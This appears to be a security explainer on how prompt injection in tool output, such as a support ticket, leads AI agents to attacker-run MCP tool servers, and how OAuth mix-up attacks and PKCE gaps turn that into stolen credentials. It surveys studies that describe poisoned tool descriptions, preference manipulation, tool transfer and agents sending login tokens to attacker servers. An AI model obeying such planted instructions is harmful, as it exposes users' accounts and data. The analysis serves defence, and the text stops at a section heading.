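# Prompt injection that leads AI agents to malicious tool servers, and what it does to login flows

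## Tool servers, injected instructions and the login step

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as fetching a page, querying a database or filing a report, and ordinary software carries it out. Tool servers are the programs that offer such actions to an agent. Agents often connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

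Many tool servers provide access to a user's private account, such as one at a document store or payment service, and the user has to log in before the agent can use it. For this, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password.

Prompt injection attacks the model rather than the login. An attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. If the text names a tool server, an agent that can pick or add its own servers may connect to it, and the server can then request a login.

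In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket. The ticket mentions a "new" reports server, M, which belongs to an attacker. The user also has an account at H, an honest document service that holds the valuable data. A ticket is a likely carrier for injected instructions because outsiders can often write one. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), an opinion piece by a builder of agent systems, also has the planted text arrive in a ticket.

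### How the agent reads the ticket

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and agents generally share its core design. The software first builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (including any the user has added through MCP servers) and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model produces either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, here a request to fetch the ticket. The software makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single turn can take hundreds of tool calls.

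In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, with the latest material added at the end. The ticket's text therefore stays in the prompt at every later step, including when the model picks the next tool, until the software condenses the history to save space.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) puts the weakness in one line of notation. Let *p* be the prompt that describes the task, *d* the outside data and *F* the model. The model then evaluates

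*F*(*p* ‖ *d*),

where ‖ means that the software joins the two strings end to end. The paper's example is an agent that has to read a bug report and fix what it finds. Whoever writes the report controls *d*, and nothing stops them from putting a task of their own into it.

Developers label each stretch of text with its role, such as system, user or tool output, and train models to give some roles more weight than others. Models should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in five different role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the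 effect of the label. The researchers then ran the classifiers on text that sounded like a user but carried a tool label. If a model relied on the label, the classifiers should have given "user" a very low probability. In three of the models, they put it at about 79 to 88 percent.

The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70 percent where they found the most. This is a correlation, but the team also rewrote one family of attack texts to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument. Their success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent, which suggests that the style was the main reason they worked.

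A crude order in a ticket won't necessarily succeed. In another of their tests, which is close to the ticket case, an agent had to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. One small open model obeyed in 26 percent of attacks, and the other models obeyed in 0 to 2 percent. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to between 56 and 70 percent. These were OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would obey the instruction in the ticket, though the explanation will probably stay accurate for longer.

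The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view by argument. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes filters, training and labels as attempts to impose the concepts of instruction and data on a technology that does not distinguish between them. SQL injection makes a database run typed-in data as a command, and programmers can prevent it by keeping the two separate. The NCSC piece says it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never have such a complete remedy, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

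### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It coordinates the model, controls which connections the agent may open, and is responsible for consent. The host creates one client for each server, a piece of software that communicates only with that server. The server provides the tools.

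One design principle of the protocol is that a server should neither read the whole conversation nor see into other servers. Connections are isolated from each other, so M cannot use its own client to see into the client for H. But the host puts what all the clients return into the same prompt, so text from the ticket system's server can steer a call to any other server the agent can reach.

A tool server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere. The host starts a local server as a process on the machine, and the server gets its credentials from its environment, for instance from a stored key. A remote server communicates over the web, and anyone can set one up. M is remote, and the OAuth login applies only to remote servers.

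The protocol makes login optional, even for remote servers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers by searching the internet for MCP's characteristic responses and then probing each candidate. Of these, 40.55 percent offered their tools to anyone who connected, 29 percent required a fixed key or token, and 30.45 percent used OAuth. (Kale cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April 2026, but the methods may well differ, so the gap between the two counts doesn't measure growth.) Keys suit a single user who sets things up by hand. OAuth is the option with a standard process for sign-in, consent and account linking, so it is the one that lets a server start a login.

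A tool server can start the login step by answering a client's ordinary request with HTTP status code 401, "Unauthorized", and the address of a document that explains where to log in. The protocol's architecture allows either the user or the model to initiate actions, and a 401 can follow a request from either.

### An honest login at H

OAuth adds an authorization server to the existing parties, which are the user, the host, the clients and the tool servers. This server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues the access token, the credential that lets its holder call a service for the user. It may belong to H or to a separate company. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, cautions against picturing an MCP deployment as a simple exchange between a user and an application.

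Suppose that the user has asked the agent to fetch a document from H. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays down the following sequence.

1. Discovery. The client sends H's tool server a request without a token and gets the 401. It fetches the document at the address in the reply and learns which authorization server H uses. Then it asks that authorization server for a description of itself: its issuer (the web address that identifies it), the pages for consent and for tokens, and the security features it supports.
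2. Registration. The client needs an ID that the authorization server will recognise. It may have one by prior arrangement. It may publish a document about itself and use the document's web address as its ID (a Client ID Metadata Document). Or it may request an ID on the spot, which is dynamic client registration.
3. Redirect. The client makes up a random secret, the code verifier, and computes a hash of it, a kind of fingerprint. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The link carries the hash, the address of H's tool server and the permissions that the client wants.
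4. Consent. The user signs in, unless the browser still holds a session from earlier. The consent screen shows the client's request for access, and the user approves or refuses.
5. Authorization code. After approval the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
6. Token exchange. The client sends the code and the code verifier to the authorization server, which checks them and returns an access token.
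7. Call. The client repeats its original request, this time with the token, and H's tool server checks the token and answers.

The user makes three decisions here. Before step 1, the user chooses H as the server to work with. Between the 401 and the browser window, the user decides whether to sign in at all for this task. The third decision is the approval in step 4. The protocol's own diagram of the flow shows only this third decision, in a note that reads "User authorizes". The diagram starts when the client contacts a server, so it leaves out the choice of server. In the accompanying text, the authorization server interacts with the user "if necessary".

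The host is supposed to handle the rest, since it manages connections and consent. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, reports that approval by a person at the host is the primary defence against the risks of agents, and often the only one. Security then depends heavily on one click, which is especially risky if the user sees it as the last obstacle to getting a ticket summary.

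The tool server influences the login by naming the authorization server in step 1. It can also list the permissions that the client should ask for, and the client must treat that list as authoritative for the current request. This is harmless with H, but M would send its own 401 with the attacker's choice of values in both fields.

### What PKCE and audience binding protect

The hash in step 3 belongs to a check with the unlovely name PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Call the code verifier *v*. The client sends only

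*c* = SHA-256(*v*)

through the browser, where SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute and, for practical purposes, impossible to reverse. In step 6 the client sends *v* itself. The authorization server hashes it and issues a token only if the result equals *c*. A thief who catches the code on its way through the browser has the code, and perhaps *c*, but cannot work out *v*, so the code is worthless to them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* makes PKCE compulsory for clients. If an authorization server's description doesn't list support for it, the client must break off.

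PKCE checks that the client finishing a login is the one that started it, but not whether the login should have started. If a client logs in at M because of instructions in a ticket, the login still passes that check.

Audience binding protects a later stage. The client names the tool server it wants to use, both in the link that opens the browser and in the token exchange, and the authorization server issues a token for that server alone. Every MCP server must refuse tokens meant for another. The client must send a server only tokens from that server's own authorization server. A server that calls a further service must get a separate token for it and may not pass along the one it received. These rules mean that M cannot use a token for M at H, and that a client that follows them won't send M a token for H. According to the Model Context Protocol, however, the binding works only where the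 authorization server supports it. Clients must name the intended server regardless, but some authorization servers may ignore the name.

The protocol had little of this at the start. The table lists its revisions, based on Zhou and colleagues and Dhamsania (2026), *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

| Revision | Rules for login at remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; developers devise their own |
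| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; dynamic client registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Audience binding; tool servers name their authorization server in a standard document |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred for registration |
| July 2026 | Dynamic client registration deprecated; clients must check which issuer an authorization response came from |

A server from early 2025 may still run on the rules of early 2025, of course. Publishing a revision updates nobody's software.

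### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this kind of problem a "confused deputy". The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a short story, nearly true by its author's account, about a company that rented out computer time.

The company kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

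Hardy considers each possible culprit and finds it hard to blame any of them. The code that wrote the output was correct at first, and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. He concludes that the compiler had authority from both its operators and its caller, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on an object named by another party, without checking that the authority should apply to that object.

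The company's first fix let the compiler declare whose authority it was acting under, but this soon grew complicated because some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy favoured using capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A caller who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler, and knowing the file's name isn't enough to gain access.

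In the ticket case, the agent is the deputy. It acts with the user's authority, but a stranger supplies the name of the server. When the client contacts M, the address carries no record that it came from a ticket rather than from the user. Audience binding goes partway towards Hardy's remedy because the token then includes the name of the service where it is valid, but it does nothing about who supplied that name.

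The comparison with Hardy's compiler slightly understates the agent's weakness. The compiler applied the wrong permission to a file name, but it always handled the name as data. A model can also treat data as an instruction, which is why the NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and would treat prompt injection as the exploitation of one.

MCP's documents use the term "confused deputy" for a narrower problem. Some tool servers are go-betweens. The agent's client logs in to them, and they log in to a third service such as GitHub or Slack. If the go-between uses the same client ID with the third service for everyone, an attacker may obtain a token without the user's consent. The protocol therefore requires the go-between to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards a login. Such servers are common. Of the 119 servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues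 could test from end to end, 81 relied on an outside service in this way.

### Four links from the ticket to the account

For the attacker to get from the ticket to the user's documents at H, four things have to happen in order.

1. The model reads the planted text and takes it for something to act on.
2. The agent chooses M, by connecting to it or by calling one of its tools.
3. A login completes, with or without a fresh decision by the user.
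4. Somebody uses the resulting credential against the user's interest.

The chain is a way of sorting evidence and doesn't describe a known incident. Each link has its own defences, and the attack fails if any one of them holds. The model may ignore the ticket, the host may refuse any server the user hasn't personally added, or the user may close the consent screen.

In the third link, a completed login does not by itself amount to theft. If the user signs in at M with an account at M, the result is a token for M, which the attacker already controls. The agent may still send M data it shouldn't in the arguments of a tool call, but the login doesn't give the attacker access to the documents at H. For that, the attacker needs a login that starts at M and produces a credential valid at H. One way to get such a credential is the mix-up attack, which predates MCP. In this attack, a client sends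 one authorization server's code or token to another, hostile authorization server.

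## Mix-up attacks before AI agents, 2016 to 2025

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) discovered the mix-up attack while trying to prove OAuth secure. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* describes their mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers, and four attacks, including the mix-up, that prevented the proof. The researchers confirmed the mix-up on two real OAuth clients, an Apache web server module and a Python library. They reported it to the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, and the group agreed that the standard needed changing. After adding fixes for all four attacks to the model, the researchers were able to prove OAuth secure within it.

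### One code, two authorization servers

The typical client in 2016 was a website with several sign-in buttons. Suppose one such site accepts accounts at H, the honest document service, and at M, which the attacker runs. Each service has its own authorization server.

A mix-up attack works only if the client uses several authorization servers, one of them hostile, and gives them all the same redirect address, the page to which they return the user's browser. Because the servers share this address, the client has to record in the user's browser session which server the user chose.

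*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, describes the following sequence, except for the "state" value, which comes from Fett and colleagues' version.

1. The user picks M on the client's site.
2. The client records M in the session and sends the browser to M's authorization server. The link carries the client's ID at M and a random value called "state", which the client expects to get back.
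3. M shows no login page. It redirects the browser straight to H's authorization server, keeps the state value and swaps in the client's ID at H, which is public information.
4. The user signs in at H and approves. H sends the browser back to the client with a code for the user's account at H.
5. The client looks in the session, finds M, and sends the code to M's token endpoint, the address where a server exchanges codes for tokens.
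6. The attacker takes the code to H and exchanges it for an access token.

H receives a genuine client ID and the client's registered redirect address, so the request passes its checks. The client gets its own state value back in the right browser, so that check passes too. But the response at step 4 doesn't identify the server that sent it, so the client relies on its record from step 2, which names the wrong server.

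A watchful user could stop this attack at step 4 by noticing that they asked for M and landed at H. In the main version in the 2016 paper, the user doesn't get that clue, because they pick H and an attacker on the same network, such as shared wifi, alters the first request so that the client records M. That version requires control of the network, while the numbered version requires only a server. The attacker in the ticket example has a server and some planted text, so the numbered version applies.

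Step 6 works as written if the client has no secret at H. If it has one, the attacker needs the client to redeem the stolen code. To do this, the attacker starts a login at the client with H and substitutes the stolen code for the one H returns. The client redeems it with its secret and logs the attacker in as the victim. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, adds a signed statement of the user's identity, but this isn't a complete defence either. *The Web SSO Standard OpenID Connect* (2017) describes two variants of the attack that achieve the same result against one OpenID Connect mode.

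### Why PKCE lets the attack through

PKCE works only as long as the thief lacks the code verifier, and in a mix-up the client hands it over with the code.

In step 2 the client sends M the hash *c* of its code verifier *v*. M copies *c* into the link to H, and H ties the code to *c*. In step 5 the client follows the PKCE rules and sends the code and *v* to the token endpoint it has on record, which is M's. The attacker passes the pair on to H. H hashes *v*, gets *c* and issues the token.

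A client with a secret is harder to attack, because the attacker has to put the victim's code through their own session. The client uses a different verifier *v*′ in that session, so H would refuse a code tied to *c*. The attacker can get around this by starting their session first, reading *c*′ = SHA-256(*v*′) from its link, and replacing *c* with *c*′ in the victim's link to H. The victim's code then matches the verifier in the attacker's session. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in PKCE but call the attack complex, because the attacker has to coordinate two sessions.

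### Two ways to identify the sender

Fett and colleagues proposed that an authorization server should include its identity in its response. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, made the proposal a standard, RFC 9207, in March 2022. The server adds its issuer address to the response as a value called "iss". The client compares this with the issuer it recorded at the start and must abandon the login if the two differ. In the example, H's response would contain H's issuer while the client has M's on record, so the client would abandon the login before step 5.

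The value is not signed and doesn't need to be, because an attacker who could alter H's response in transit could already read the code and would not need a mix-up.

This defence depends on H as well as the client. A server can announce in its published description that it sends "iss", and a client must then reject any response from that server that lacks it. M's operator has good reason not to announce support. If M doesn't announce it and H doesn't send "iss", the client receives a response without the value in a login that it attributes to M, and the standard permits the client to continue.

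The other defence gives each issuer a separate redirect address. The client checks that the response arrived at the address assigned to the server it has on record. If M sends the user to H with H's redirect address, the response arrives there while the client has M on record, so the client detects the mismatch. If M substitutes the redirect address assigned to M, H should refuse the request because the client never registered that address with H. If H lets anyone register a client, the attacker may be able to get round this by registering a new one at H with M's redirect address.

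RFC 9700, the best-practice document that Lodderstedt and colleagues published in January 2025, requires any client that can interact with more than one authorization server to have a defence against mix-ups. The client should use "iss" or an equivalent, and may use separate redirect addresses only where that isn't available. The document also warns clients against recording only the address of the consent page, because an attacker can list H's consent page as their own alongside a token endpoint that they control.

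### Why the attack seemed marginal

For years the first condition rarely held in a form attackers could use. OAuth's designers assumed that developers would know the servers' addresses when they set up a client. A typical website offered a few well-known providers, so an attacker would have had to take over one of them or persuade the developer to add a hostile one. Luo, Wang and colleagues call the classic attack impractical for this reason in *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (USENIX Security 2025). They add that earlier research had not produced complete exploits against real deployments.

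Fett and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Dynamic client registration already let a client use any provider on the spot, including a malicious one, and they thought such clients would obviously choose a single redirect address. They were right, but few such clients existed, and the clients' registration tools were for developers rather than users. A site with three sign-in buttons, all chosen by its owner, remains a poor target.

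### Platforms where anyone can publish a connector

Integration platforms changed this. A user links accounts at many services to one platform, which then acts on them, for example by saving email attachments to a file store. Luo and colleagues count workflow tools such as Microsoft Power Automate, voice assistants such as Amazon Alexa and smart-home systems such as Google Home among these platforms. The platform is the OAuth client, and each connected app brings its own authorization server. In an open marketplace, anyone can write such an app.

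On an integration platform, a big company runs the client and strangers supply the authorization servers. This reverses the usual trust arrangement in OAuth, where a big provider such as Google runs the authorization server and strangers write the clients. Vetting gives limited protection because the app developer still controls the server after the platform approves the app, and can wait until then to make it malicious. Some platforms also let developers share an app by private link without vetting.

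Luo and colleagues call the resulting attack cross-app OAuth account takeover (COAT). It follows the sequence above, with a malicious app as M and an honest app as H. Finally, the attacker submits the stolen code through their own account on the platform, which links the victim's email or file store to the attacker's account. Because platforms usually ask for broad permissions, this often amounts to control of the victim's whole email or storage account.

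The researchers tested 18 platforms with open marketplaces, and 16 were vulnerable. Eleven allowed account takeover. The other five allowed a reverse attack in which the attacker's account at H is linked to the victim's platform account, so anything the victim saves to H goes to the attacker. All eight virtual assistants, all four smart-home systems and four of the six workflow tools were vulnerable. The other two workflow tools, Zapier and IFTTT, already compared an app's identifier in the session with the one in the redirect address. Three platforms supported PKCE, which made no difference. These results describe the platforms before the researchers worked with the affected vendors on repairs.

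They also examined what happens to the user's approval at H. Many authorization servers skip the consent screen if the user has a live session and has approved the same client before. All users of a platform usually share one client ID per app, so if the user has already connected H legitimately, that counts as prior approval when the malicious app sends the browser there. At some servers, a value in the link determines whether the consent screen appears, and the attacker can set that value because they write the link to H in step 3. The researchers confirmed that this worked at GitHub, Dropbox and Xiaomi.

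On nine of the platforms, one click on a crafted link could be enough for the attack to work, and the attacker didn't have to publish the app. Instead of approving access at H, the user only had to click on something that didn't mention H. In Power Automate, the flaw exposed more than 50 of Microsoft's own applications, including Outlook and OneDrive.

### Should every server have to send "iss"?

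In December 2025 and January 2026, members of the IETF's OAuth working group argued over whether OAuth 2.1, the coming revision of the standard, should require "iss". The draft left it optional.

Supporters pointed out that it only requires a server to return a constant. Once a large provider does so, all its clients can start checking the value without anyone updating a registration. Separate redirect addresses put the work on client developers, who are far more numerous and usually know less about OAuth than the people who run authorization servers.

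The case against a general requirement drew on the research into platforms. A client can easily verify an issuer if the server publishes a description of itself at the issuer's address, but many servers don't. For those, Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett say the client must rely on "deployment-specific ways" of knowing which issuer to expect. Few servers sent "iss" at the time, and a platform with a thousand connectors would have had to wait for each server to add it. With separate redirect addresses, the platform can protect all its connectors using OAuth as it stands. Migration is slow, however, because customers who registered the old address at a service have to change it there themselves.

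Luo and colleagues also object that several apps on a platform can share one issuer, in which case the issuer value doesn't show which app a response belongs to. They recommend that the platform assign each app its own identifier.

The two sides partly agreed. The member who proposed requiring "iss" accepted that separate addresses were the better remedy for now, because so few servers supported "iss", but wanted more servers to support it. People on both sides also favoured requiring it in MCP, where authorization servers already have to publish a description. The objection to the requirement looks sound for a platform that configures its connectors by hand, since a defence that depends on every server supporting "iss" leaves users exposed through any server that doesn't yet support it.

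### The IETF draft and AI agents

*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) extends the official advice to these platforms. The July 2026 text is a working draft, so its rules may still change. It broadens COAT from apps to "toolkits", which are sets of tools that share an OAuth configuration, and names "an agentic AI service" as one place where a user might authorize several toolkits.

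The draft requires a client to give each connection its own identifier, put it in the redirect address and compare it with the one stored in the session. Separate addresses without the comparison don't help. A client may rely on "iss" instead, but only if it also looks up the server's endpoints from the issuer during the login. If it uses endpoints entered earlier in a settings form, nothing ties the token endpoint to the issuer.

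Some agent developers let an outside service handle the whole login. This service, called a "token vault", stores tokens for many customers' applications. A malicious customer can add a toolkit aimed at a service that another customer's users have linked. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) presented attacks of this kind across agents, tools and users at the Black Hat security conference.

Two other attacks in the draft need no hostile authorization server. In one, the attacker starts a login under their own identity at the client and sends the link to a victim. If the client doesn't check that the same user started and finished the login, the victim's approval gives the attacker access. The PKCE check still passes because the victim's browser completes the whole exchange. In the other, which resembles the confused-deputy problem of MCP's go-between servers, H applies a user's consent for one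 of a go-between's applications to the next.

Würtele and colleagues treat automatic approval as an ordinary part of the main attack, noting that when H would ask for consent, the user "might not be prompted for re-consent" because of implicit or earlier approvals. Their attack begins when the victim selects the hostile toolkit, "e.g., by initiating a tool use on an agentic AI service", and their description of it doesn't mention prompt injection. Luo and colleagues name ChatGPT Plugins as an example of a virtual assistant, but in their threat model, too, the victim links the malicious app or clicks a link. If a model picked M because of a planted instruction, it would replace the user in step 1, and the remaining messages could stay the same.

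## How tool output leads a model to an attacker's server, 2025 and 2026

Text planted in the ticket can lead an agent to M by three routes. The agent may search a catalogue of tools and choose one of M's. It may take M's address from the text and either connect to M or install whatever it finds at that address. It may also add M to its own settings, so that the host loads M as though the user had added it. These routes require different permissions, and each takes a different decision away from the user.

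### Choosing from a catalogue

If an agent has a few dozen tools, all their names and descriptions fit in the prompt, and the model picks one. *MPMA* (2025), a paper on manipulating this choice, points out that neither the host nor the model can see how the tool server works internally. The model has to rely on the operator's description of what a tool does.

If there are thousands of tools, the list won't fit comfortably in a prompt, so the agent's software narrows it down first. Engineers call this stage retrieval. A program turns the user's request *q* and each tool's description *d* into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then scores each tool, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

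*s*(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) / (|*E*(*q*)| |*E*(*d*)|),

where *E* turns a text into a vector. The tools with the highest scores go to the model, which picks one. M's tool has to get through both stages, so

P(chosen) = P(retrieved) × P(picked, given that it was retrieved).

The score depends only on wording. It takes no account of who runs the server, and the attacker writes the description of M's tool.

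*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists attacks on each stage. To influence retrieval, an attacker can pack a description with hundreds of common search terms, or word it to match the vectors of common requests. Phrases such as "recommended" or "most secure" can be enough to sway the model's choice.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents ToolHijacker, a method that attacks both stages of tool selection, retrieval and the model's choice among the retrieved tools. The attacker cannot see the target's model or retriever, so they develop the malicious tool's description against a substitute "shadow" model. The researchers tested the method on eight models and four retrievers, using two collections of tool-use tasks. On one collection, MetaTool, the attack succeeded in 96.43 percent of attempts with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as the shadow and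 OpenAI's GPT-4o as the target. The retriever returned the attacker's tool every time in that test, so the few failures apparently occurred when the model chose a tool. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to keep instructions and data apart, did not stop the attack, which succeeded in 99.71 percent of attempts under StruQ.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may well be harder to mislead. The retrieval result will probably hold for longer, because training a model to be more careful doesn't change the retriever that runs before it.

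Much cruder text can also work. In an example from *MPMA*, an agent with only honest servers picks an ordinary weather tool. When one server describes its tool as the best in the world, the model picks that tool and repeats the claim as its reason. When the description is subtler and reads like advertising copy, the model justifies its choice by saying the tool is reliable and precise.

To use this route, an attacker needs an entry in a catalogue that the agent searches, which doesn't seem hard to get. OX Security reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that 9 of the 11 MCP registries (public directories of servers) it tried accepted a malicious test entry. The agent must also be allowed to use the servers it finds without asking the user. The user then doesn't choose the service, and finds out which server handled the request only afterwards, if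 at all.

The ticket can help the attacker even if it contains no instructions. If it mentions a new reports server, the agent may search for those words, and the attacker can write M's description to match them.

### What happens after the pick

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used working tools to test attacks on tool selection. They began with 304 benign tools from 25 servers and 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They made 405 attack tools by altering names, descriptions, parameters or replies, then combined these with the tasks and six harmful goals to produce 2,000 test cases. They ran the cases on ten models and judged each attack by inspecting the agent's workspace afterwards, for example to see whether sensitive data had changed.

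Three of the attacks target how the model selects tools. Name collision gives the attacker's tool almost the same name as a legitimate one. Preference manipulation adds praise for the tool to its description. In tool transfer, a tool returns a message that it is no longer available and directs the model to a replacement, which carries out the attack.

Picking the wrong tool does no damage by itself, so the researchers paired each trick with a harmful follow-up. These included a false error message with instructions to take an unrelated action, a reply made to look as if it came from the user, and, mildest of all, a parameter for information the tool doesn't need, such as the model's name. The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded.

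| Selection trick and follow-up | Average of ten models | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision, false error | 14.62% | 15.00% | 0.00% |
| Preference manipulation, false error | 30.38% | 35.00% | 1.25% |
| Preference manipulation, posing as the user | 32.44% | 18.75% | 0.00% |
| Preference manipulation, needless parameter | 42.50% | 25.00% | 86.25% |
| Tool transfer, needless parameter | 53.75% | 87.50% | 75.00% |

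These scores are lower limits on how often a model picked the wrong tool, because a model could pick that tool and then ignore the follow-up. The difference is large for GPT-5, which almost never obeyed false errors or replies posing as the user, even when no selection trick was involved. Its scores of zero are therefore weak evidence of which tools it picked. It nearly always filled in the needless parameter, and its score with that follow-up was 86.25 percent, so it must have picked the boastful tool in at least that share of those tests.

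It is hard to tell from the other models' scores how often they picked the boastful tool, regardless of whether the follow-up attack worked. GPT-4o-mini fell for a boast followed by a reply posing as the user in 53.75 percent of cases, so it often picked the boastful tool. When the follow-up was the needless parameter, the combined attack worked only 5 percent of the time, although the model supplied that parameter in 95 percent of tests without the boast.

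Tool transfer is the most similar of these attacks to the ticket, because both announce a replacement. In more than half of the cases, the agent switched to the replacement and gave it the extra information. But the attacker controlled both tools, and both were already in the agent's list. It is also unclear whether the agent had a legitimate tool for the same job, because the paper's text and its breakdown of the tests support different answers.

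Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because the attacks require tool calls, which capable models make more reliably. GPT-5 fits this pattern poorly, since it completed 84.33 percent of users' tasks under attack, the second-highest share, but attacks on it succeeded less often than on the average model. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

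### Poisoned descriptions and injected results

A tool's description can also contain a direct instruction to the model. Because the description is in the prompt from the start, the model reads the instruction while planning and may follow it without calling the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the attack worked in 20.21 percent of cases on average, but in 66.89 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet and never with Llama-3.3-70B.

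Beurer-Kellner and Fischer found in 2025 that one server's descriptions could change how an agent used another server's tools, according to *ToolTweak* (2025), a paper on another attack on tool selection. An attacker could use this to read secrets and private messages, even though the connections were isolated from each other. An operator can also publish a harmless tool and make it malicious after users have accepted it, which researchers call a "rug pull". Developers of malicious apps on integration platforms could do the same.

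Tool poisoning works only if the model already receives the server's descriptions, either because the user connected the server or because a catalogue search returned it. It can make a malicious server more powerful, but it doesn't explain how the agent reached that server.

An injected result from a legitimate tool can name a server the agent has never used. The closest test in the benchmark is retrieval injection, in which a legitimate tool returns poisoned data. It succeeded in 20 percent of cases on average. Five of the ten models never followed the injected instructions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 followed them in 75 percent of cases. The instructions were to carry out a harmful action with tools the agent already had, such as ending a process on the machine. The success rate for the ticket could be higher, because its request looks much more innocent, or lower, because the agent would need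 a way to reach a server outside its list.

An attacker can more easily steer an agent between servers it already has if the host doesn't ask the user before each call. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* reports that in 2025, once a user had added a server, the coding assistant Windsurf ran all of that server's tools without confirmation, and that no setting let the user require confirmation. Users could, however, disable individual tools. In the blog's demonstration, a comment in a source file led the agent to take a message from a private Slack channel and post it in a public one. The blogger reported the problem on May 30, 2025, and published after hearing little back. Windsurf's chief executive then told the blogger that fixes were under way.

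### An address in the text

If M is not in any catalogue and the ticket gives its web address, the attacker needs only a server and the text in the ticket. The agent needs a way to add a server from its address. A host can provide a tool for this, but a coding agent that can run commands and install software may not need one.

If the host adds a server without confirmation, the user has no say in whether to let a new party in. A confirmation prompt leaves that decision to the user, who must make it mostly from a name and an address that the attacker supplied.

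Even a host that asks for approval may show the user too little to decide well. The code editor Cursor accepts installation links that contain a server's whole configuration. The security company Proofpoint tested these links in January 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *'CursorJack' Attack Path Exposes Code Execution Risk in AI Development Environment*. A user who clicked a crafted link and gave one approval could end up running an attacker's commands or installing a malicious remote server, depending on the configuration. The installation dialog looked the same for trusted and untrusted sources. Proofpoint found no version of the attack that worked without a click.

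In that attack, a person clicks the link and gives the approval. An agent could still help the attacker by repeating the link in its summary of the ticket, where the link would look like the agent's own advice. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a similar step that the security firm Forever Security used in an attack on local files. A developer asks a coding assistant to set up a project by following the project's instructions. The assistant offers a link to a file in the project, and the developer clicks it.

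Forever Security has also shown an agent adopting an attacker's server address, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The researchers wrote an instruction file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In it, they described their server as a company's internal gateway and asked the agent to send it the requests meant for Anthropic's model. Claude Code saved the new address in about half of the tests. Each redirected request included the user's login token. When the researchers sent a captured token to Anthropic's service, it treated them as the user. They took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

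The attacker's server impersonated the model service rather than a tool server. The client already held a valid token and sent it to the wrong address, so there was no new login and neither PKCE nor the consent screen was involved. MCP's token rules forbid this with tool servers. The planted text also had an advantage over the ticket, because coding agents treat these instruction files as guidance from the developer. The success rate of one half therefore doesn't apply to text in a tool result.

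### Writing to the agent's settings

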